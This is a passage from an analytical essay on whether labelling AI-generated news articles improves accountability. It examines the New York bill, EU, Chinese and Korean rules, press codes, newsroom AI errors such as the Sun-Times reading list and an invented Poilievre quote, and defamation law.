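The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press told Ethics and Journalism that the bill would make news organisations adopt the government's preferred message when they label their work. He thinks singling out one technology forces news organisations to take a position on a public controversy.

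The label "Substantially created by generative artificial intelligence" is a factual description, so it is less objectionable than a slogan. But in the bill's findings, lawmakers declare a strong government interest in preserving "human news work" and an urgent need to stop companies from using AI at journalists' expense. A court could therefore see the label as a way to discourage a kind of journalism the legislature dislikes, and not only as information for readers.

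Calvert expects courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. He cites *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a newspaper's choice of what to print. The copyright exemption could make the bill harder to defend, because it would leave many AI-assisted articles without the label that lawmakers consider important.

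Supporters of the bill reply that voluntary rules don't work. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, points out that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines whenever they like and that nobody can enforce them. Russell and colleagues' audit partly supports him, since newspapers rarely disclosed the AI use it found. A law might therefore be useful, but it could still be unconstitutional. Supporters are also encouraged by a New York law that requires advertisers to label AI-generated performers, but that law is a weak precedent because American courts give advertising less protection than journalism.

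Enforcement is a more practical concern, because the bill would let the attorney general issue subpoenas to find out how a newspaper had made an article. An attorney general who disliked a newspaper's coverage of the state government could use an AI complaint as a reason to examine its drafts. Rottman also warns that a court could halt publication of unlabelled material. A newspaper could normally avoid that by adding the label, but one that refused on principle might have to take the article down.

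Publishers might also break the law without meaning to. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, objects that "substantially" is too vague for newsrooms to know when they must disclose AI use. The New York State Broadcasters Association adds that a station could be liable for a national or international story from an outside supplier even if it didn't know AI had been used. Lawmakers could fix both problems by defining "substantially" and punishing only publishers that knew about the AI use. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) argues that the law would burden the smallest outlets most. Pangram flagged AI text far more often at smaller papers, so those papers would probably need more labels, and they have fewer staff to track them.

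An exemption for reviewed text, like the one in the EU, would mean most newspapers didn't have to label AI-written articles. The constitutional objection would remain, because the state would still be requiring sites that publish unreviewed text to print a statement. The exemption could also make investigations more intrusive, since officials would have to find out whether an editor had checked an article.

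### China and South Korea

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, are much broader than the European rule. Companies that offer AI writing services must add a visible label to the text they generate, unless a user asks for unlabelled text and accepts responsibility for labelling it. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. Anyone who publishes the text online must declare that AI generated it. Platforms check for hidden labels and can mark a post as suspected AI content even if its author declared nothing.

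The Chinese rules don't exempt text that an editor has reviewed, and they don't depend on whether it concerns a matter of public interest. The same three publications would therefore face different duties under each set of rules:

| Rules | AI draft that an editor checked | Automated site that nobody checks | Hobby newsletter written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(4) | No label | Label, if it covers matters of public interest | No label |
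| New York bill | Label, unless copyright could protect the article | Label, in most cases | Label if it reports news, unless copyright could protect it |
| China | Declaration if published online | Declaration | Declaration |

Under China's approach, readers would learn more often that AI was involved, but not whether anyone had checked the text. The approach also relies on platforms examining what people post, which would worry the American critics even more than New York's bill does.

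South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that offer AI products and services to tell users that a product runs on generative AI and to mark its output. A newspaper that only uses another company's chatbot to write an article is a user, so the act doesn't require it to disclose this to readers.

### What press regulators require

Press regulators can go beyond the law because publishers agree to follow their codes. In the UK, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) handles complaints about most national newspapers, though not the Guardian or the Financial Times. It applies the Editors' Code, whose first clause requires newspapers to take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information. The 2021 version of the code doesn't mention AI.

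Under that clause, someone complaining about an accurate but unlabelled AI article would have to show that the missing label itself misled readers. That would be difficult for a routine weather report but easier for an article published under the name of an invented reporter, such as Margaux Blanchard, because the byline is false whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

The preamble to the German Press Council's code makes publications responsible for all their editorial content, including content generated by AI. The preamble itself doesn't require them to label AI-generated content.

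In 2023 the council reprimanded the magazine Die Aktuelle over an "interview" with the former racing driver Michael Schumacher, who has not spoken publicly since a skiing accident in 2013. AI had generated his answers. The magazine advertised the interview on its cover as his first and revealed the use of AI only inside. The council said the magazine had seriously misled its readers. That reasoning would be harder to apply to an accurate article whose only fault was a missing AI label.

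## Who answers for errors, and does disclosure change that?

The EU's exemption for reviewed text requires someone to hold editorial responsibility, which means accepting in advance that they will answer for what they publish. Accountability comes after a mistake, and it requires that people can find out who was responsible and that this person or company faces consequences. A publisher may have to correct the error publicly, a supplier may lose a contract, a journalist may be disciplined, and someone the article harmed may sue. None of this can happen to a language model, which is also why journals refuse to list one as an author.

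### Do AI-written articles contain more errors?

Russell and colleagues checked the facts in 200 articles from their audit of American newspapers, 100 that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim in 41 of the AI-generated articles and in five of the human-written ones. They use "hallucination" for both groups, so the term includes ordinary human mistakes.

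Some of the errors were easy to check. In an article about its own history, The Advocate-Messenger said it printed five days a week, when it printed only two. The Santa Fe Reporter gave 2030 as the end of a programme that was due to expire in 2027. Other errors depended more on judgement. Most of the quotations in a Suncoast News report on a county board meeting didn't appear in the transcript, but many were close to what people had said. Human reporters also tidy up quotations, so a strict checker would count more errors than a lenient one.

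In describing this check, Russell and colleagues don't say how they chose the 200 articles, or whether the checkers knew which ones Pangram had flagged. A checker who expects fabrications may search harder for them. The two groups of articles may also have come from different kinds of newspapers. AI-written articles are more common at small papers, which have fewer editors, so understaffing could explain part of the gap.

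These weaknesses probably don't explain the whole gap in error rates. If the articles were a random sample, the true rates could plausibly be 32% to 51% for AI-generated articles and 2% to 11% for human-written ones. Even if the checkers missed half of the human-written articles that contained errors, the AI-generated ones would still be about four times as likely to contain one.

If these error rates hold for the whole audit, most of the faulty articles would still be human-written, leaving aside the mixed articles, which the researchers didn't check. Out of 1,000 articles, about 52 would be AI-generated, and 21 of those would contain an error. About 909 would be human-written, and 45 of those would contain one. AI-generated articles would be 5% of the total but about a third of the faulty ones.

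The comparison gives readers a good reason to want labels, but it can't show that labels reduce errors, because it didn't compare labelled AI-generated articles with unlabelled ones. At the 3.5% disclosure rate from the same audit, only three or four of the 100 AI-generated articles would have had a label, which is far too few for that comparison. Even in a larger sample, labelled articles might have fewer errors only because newspapers that label them may also check their facts more carefully.

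### Corrections and the Sacramento Bee

In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used McClatchy's AI tool to make a new version of its reporting on sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women, according to CJR. The reporters who reviewed the new version missed the mistake, and the paper later removed the sentence without publishing a correction.

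Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, described the change as a matter of clarity. He said an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. But if readers could have attributed the statement to the wrong witness, the paper should have told those who had already read the article, because they had no way of knowing it had changed.

A label would have made little difference here. The Bee's stories from this tool normally carry the line "story produced with AI assistance", so readers presumably already knew about the AI. The line didn't prevent the error or make the paper admit it afterwards. A newspaper can disclose how it made an article without correcting what was wrong with it, and vice versa. A link to the original article would have been more useful, because a careful reader could have compared the two versions.

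The case also raises the question of who in a newsroom takes the blame. A labour negotiator for McClatchy had told the Bee's union that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". After the error, Farmer said that the company's journalists had reviewed the article and confirmed that it was factual. Together, these statements leave the reporters responsible for a kind of mistake that the company had said the tool doesn't make. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to absorb a collision. The person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failures, even with little control over it.

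CapRadio's *The Sacramento Bee's use of AI leads to protest amongst reporters* (2026) reports that more than 30 of the paper's 40 journalists were by then withholding their bylines from the AI tool's stories. They had announced this to managers in a letter on March 27, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. Removing their names protects them from readers' blame but not from the company's, because they still have to approve the text.

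### Suppliers and the Chicago Sun-Times

On May 18, 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times published a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index". More than half of the books on its list of recommendations didn't exist. The novelist Min Jin Lee had to tell people she had never written a novel called *Nightshade Market*. The Philadelphia Inquirer had printed the same guide three days earlier.

The guide had passed through several hands:

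1. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, used AI to research the list and didn't check the results. He had put the package together in February, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.
2. King Features, a syndicator owned by the magazine company Hearst, sold the guide to newspapers. It bans AI-created content and said that Buscaglia hadn't disclosed his AI use. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, noted that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing his work.
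3. The Sun-Times's circulation department, which handles sales and subscriptions, bought the guide to save money.
4. Nobody at Chicago Public Media, the newspaper's owner, reviewed it. A vice president explained in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that the company had wrongly assumed the supplier would have an editorial process.

Everyone in this chain trusted the work of the person or tool before them. King Features dropped Buscaglia, who said he was "completely at fault". But Melissa Bell, chief executive of Chicago Public Media, counted five human mistakes, including her own quick approval of the deal with King Features, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*.

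The Sun-Times couldn't have put an AI label on the guide because it didn't know AI had been used. It did know that King Features had made the guide, but didn't tell readers. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List* reported that Bell called this "equally unacceptable". The newspaper now requires licensed content to state where it comes from, and has its standards team and newsroom editors review it. Naming King Features would have shown readers who else to blame, but only a review could have caught the invented books, which would have taken a few minutes with a library catalogue.

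More would have changed if Buscaglia had told King Features that he used a model. The syndicator would have had to reject the list or accept it knowing that he had broken the rules. If it had accepted the list, it could no longer have blamed everything on a freelancer who hid his methods. Disclosure within a supply chain therefore moves some of the responsibility to the buyer, because a company that knows a model helped compile a list and prints it without checking has made its own mistake.

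If a contributor gives a false attestation, the publisher can also treat it as a breach of contract. But AI use is harder to prove than many other breaches. When the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland removed Victoria Goldiee's article, its editor said the apparently fabricated quotations broke her contractual obligations, Tobitt reports. He didn't need to show that AI had written them. A publisher might therefore gain more from asking contributors to promise that they have spoken to everyone they quote, which an editor can check by phone.

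Contracts are of little use against someone using a false identity. In September 2026 Science magazine discovered that it had published an article by a person impersonating the British journalist Caroline Williams, and it has been trying to recover the £1,000 fee. Any attestation from this contributor would presumably have been false too.

### Discipline and the invented Poilievre quotation

On April 14, 2026, The New York Times reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had secured a majority in parliament. The article quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, attacking the "turncoats" who had left his party to join Carney's. He had supposedly said this in a speech in March, but the quotation was invented.

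The next day, a reader named Iris wrote to the reporter on Bluesky that she had looked through Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the remark. The Times corrected the article on May 1, according to Cyca (2026) in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. By then the quotation had been online for 17 days and had appeared in print on page A7, as Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* pointed out. A spokesperson explained that the reporter, the paper's Canada bureau chief, didn't use Bluesky regularly.

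The reporter had asked an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. It gave her links to a video of a speech and text that looked like a transcript but was a summary of his views. In an editors' note below the article, the Times explained how the mistake had happened and said the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned".

Few newsroom rules would have required a label on this article, because AI had helped with the research and, as far as anyone knows, didn't write the rest of it. A general line such as "AI assisted with research" wouldn't have directed anyone to the false quotation. A link to the speech would have worked better, because a reporter looking for the remark in the video to add the link would have discovered that it wasn't there. If she had added the link without watching, any reader could have found the problem.

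Cyca accepts that reporters make honest mistakes but thinks that copying quotations from generative AI is more serious, because these tools are known to invent things. She also objects that publications drop freelancers at once for AI errors, while the Times treated a bureau chief mildly. Tobitt's list contains enough cases for a rough comparison:

| Writer | What AI produced | What happened to the writer |
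|---|---|---|
| Marco Buscaglia, freelance for King Features | Invented books | Dropped |
| Alex Preston, freelance for The New York Times | Passages from a Guardian review | Dropped |
| A staff reporter at Ars Technica | Invented quotations | Fired |
| A journalist at Berlingske, a Danish newspaper | Invented and distorted quotations and sources | Suspended |
| Peter Vandermeersch, a fellow at Mediahuis | Invented quotations on his own blog | Suspended from the fellowship |
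| The New York Times's Canada bureau chief | An invented quotation | The paper stated publicly that she should have checked |

Staff journalists also lost their positions, so employment status alone doesn't explain the difference. The offences also differed. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Menno van den Bos, a Dutch journalist, found fabricated quotations in 15 of Vandermeersch's 53 posts. Vandermeersch admitted that he had noticed false quotations in two articles months earlier and hadn't corrected them. The bureau chief's known error was one quotation. Cyca's suspicion is reasonable, but six cases with so many differences can't show whether the bureau chief's rank protected her.

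Labels affect discipline mainly by making concealment a separate offence. If a newsroom allows labelled AI drafts, a reporter who gets a fact wrong in one has made an error, and has also broken a rule if they hid the use of AI. But a label wouldn't have protected the reporter at Ars Technica. The site allows AI-generated material only if it is labelled and published as a demonstration, and attributing invented quotes to a real person is unacceptable even with a label.

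### Defamation

Suppose a model drafts the library article and adds a false claim that a councillor took money from a developer who wanted the site. The editor misses the claim, and the newspaper publishes it. The councillor can sue for defamation, which covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation.

In the United States, the councillor must also prove that the newspaper was at fault, and the degree of fault required depends on who is suing. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official has to show "actual malice", meaning that the newspaper knew the claim was false or seriously doubted it. If the claim had been about the librarian instead, she would probably count as a private person and would generally have to prove only negligence, meaning that the newspaper took less care than it should have.

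A newspaper can't escape liability for a defamatory sentence by pointing out that software wrote it. Someone who repeats a defamatory claim is usually as liable as the person who first made it. But many states protect newspapers that reprint a report from a reputable news agency without reason to doubt it. A newspaper might use that defence for an article it bought from a syndicator, but it would struggle to use it for a chatbot's draft, because it would have difficulty arguing that it had no reason to expect mistakes.

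A label doesn't change whether the accusation is false or how much harm it does, but it may become evidence of fault. If the newspaper wrote "AI produced this article and it may contain errors" and nobody checked the draft, the librarian's lawyer could argue that the paper knew about the risk and published anyway. This argument would help the councillor less, because knowing that AI sometimes makes things up isn't the same as doubting this particular sentence, and American courts don't treat a failure to investigate alone as actual malice.

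If an editor questions the claim about the councillor but publishes it anyway, the councillor has better evidence for a libel suit than if the editor had never read the draft. American libel law therefore gives newspapers only a weak reason to check AI text about public officials. English law gives them a stronger one, because a claimant doesn't have to prove that the newspaper was careless. A newspaper that can't show the claim was true may rely on a public-interest defence, but it must have reasonably believed that publishing was in the public interest, which is hard to argue if nobody checked the facts.

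Most AI errors will never lead to a libel case, because an invented novel or a wrong expiry date usually harms nobody's reputation. Even an invented quotation may not support a claim. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that deliberately changing someone's words doesn't count as knowing falsehood unless it materially changes their meaning. If the "turncoats" remark was a fair summary of Poilievre's views, a claim under American law would be weak, although inventing a quotation is still a serious journalistic failure. Readers therefore depend mostly on publications to correct errors and discipline those responsible.

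### Why a newspaper can't rely on a chatbot's disclaimer

AI companies warn users that their chatbots make mistakes, and in *Walters v. OpenAI* such warnings helped OpenAI win. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused in the lawsuit of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl soon found that the claim was false and didn't publish it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

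A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. OpenAI had warned users about inaccurate answers, and ChatGPT had told Riehl during the conversation that it couldn't open the document he had linked to. The court decided that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. It also found that Walters couldn't recover damages and hadn't proved OpenAI was at fault, so the warnings weren't the only reason he lost. The ruling came from a state trial court and doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

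A newspaper that printed the same claim under an AI label would be in a much weaker position than OpenAI. Riehl was one sceptical user who had material to check the answer against. The newspaper would be telling thousands of people, most of whom have never seen the lawsuit and who read newspapers partly because they expect someone to have verified the facts. A newspaper also decides what to print, whereas OpenAI didn't choose to publish that particular sentence about Walters.

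The wording of a label also affects whether it can serve as a disclaimer. "AI wrote this article and an editor checked it" can't, because it encourages readers to rely on the article, while a chatbot's disclaimer tells users not to rely on the answer. Rappler's warning that its AI summaries "may have errors" is closer to OpenAI's disclaimer, but a court would probably still ask how an ordinary reader understood the specific accusation. A newspaper that prints a false charge of bribery therefore can't expect a general warning at the top of the article to protect it.

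### How disclosure could make people more accountable

Labels may lead more people to check an article's sources, as they seemed to in a laboratory study by Prajod and colleagues. The readers who exposed the reading list and the Poilievre quotation had no label, but they happened to know about books or Canadian politics. A label might prompt someone without that knowledge to look up a surprising claim.

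Readers can also prove a specific disclosure false. "Produced with AI assistance" commits a newspaper to almost nothing. But if the newspaper says an editor checked a council vote against the minutes, and the minutes show a different result, the editor either didn't check or checked badly. Readers can point to that failure without having to argue about whether the newspaper was careful in general.

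Russell and colleagues recommend that reporters keep notes or logs of their AI use, partly so that they can write more informative disclosures. After an error, a newsroom could also use a log of the prompts, the model's draft and the editor's changes to find out whether the reporter's notes were wrong, the model invented something or an editor introduced the mistake. It could then correct other articles made in the same way. An editor or a court might need to see the log, but readers wouldn't.

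Accountability for errors depends on someone being willing to act. McClatchy already knew that its tool had produced the Swalwell article, and it apparently had a rule requiring a correction, but it didn't issue one. More disclosure about the AI wouldn't have changed that.

### How disclosure could let people avoid blame

A publisher can use a disclosure to shift blame to its software. In May 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken published a fact box about an author that contained false claims about his books and prizes. In its correction, the paper linked the errors to a test of new AI tools based on its own archive and admitted that nobody had checked the box properly. But its editor-in-chief told the trade magazine Journalisten that the person responsible had searched in an open AI tool instead of using the paper's fact-box tool, according to Tobitt. The correction gave readers the impression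 that an experiment had gone wrong, when someone had used the wrong software and skipped the check.

A disclosure can also leave readers without a person to hold responsible. In September 2026 the reporter Kaitlin Durbin discovered that Cleveland.com had published a story under her name during her honeymoon, though she had neither written nor reviewed it. The site changed the byline to "Cleveland.com Express Desk". According to its profile, the desk uses AI tools and staff review the results. The new byline is more accurate, but a reader who finds a mistake no longer knows who approved the story. Naming the editor who reviewed the story would solve this.

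A warning that an article may contain errors also shifts the work of checking to readers, which is unfair when the newspaper has the only notes from an interview.

Little research has examined whom readers hold responsible for AI errors in news, so it is uncertain whether they accept any of these attempts to move the blame. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) offers a distant comparison. Participants considered crashes in which a human and a machine shared control, and they blamed the human more when both had made mistakes. If news readers think similarly, naming its AI tool won't spare a newspaper much criticism, but the blame may fall on the reporter who reviewed the draft when it belongs to the company that chose the tool.

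### Could a label make journalists less careful?

A journalist who has warned readers about AI may feel less need to check the text. The best-known evidence for an effect like this comes from research on financial conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each guesser got a suggested value from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. The guessers earned more for accurate guesses, but some advisers earned more if the guess was too high.

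These advisers suggested about $20 on average when their motive was secret and about $24 when the guessers knew about it, while advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16. The guessers made some allowance for the disclosed conflict, but not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off. Cain and colleagues proposed that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the guessers to discount what they said, or because they felt that giving bad advice was more acceptable once the guessers had been warned.

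Only the second explanation applies easily to newspapers. An editor has no reason to exaggerate the number of votes against a library to make up for readers' doubts, and she gains nothing if the number is wrong. She does save time by checking less, and a label could make that feel more acceptable. But newspapers that publish mistakes lose readers' trust and sometimes advertisers, a risk that the advisers in the experiment didn't face.

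Later research on advice points the other way. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it, so that they could truthfully report having none. Newsrooms have that choice too under a rule like the EU's, because an editor can avoid the label by reviewing the AI draft or asking the reporter to write the story herself. If a rule requires the same vague label on all AI text, an editor who checks the draft carefully must still use it.

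A newsroom could test which effect is stronger by giving editors AI drafts with planted errors and telling a random half of the editors that the articles will carry an AI label. If those editors caught fewer errors than the rest, the worry about carelessness would be justified. The test could also include a label that names the editor, since people may check more carefully when readers will know who approved the article.
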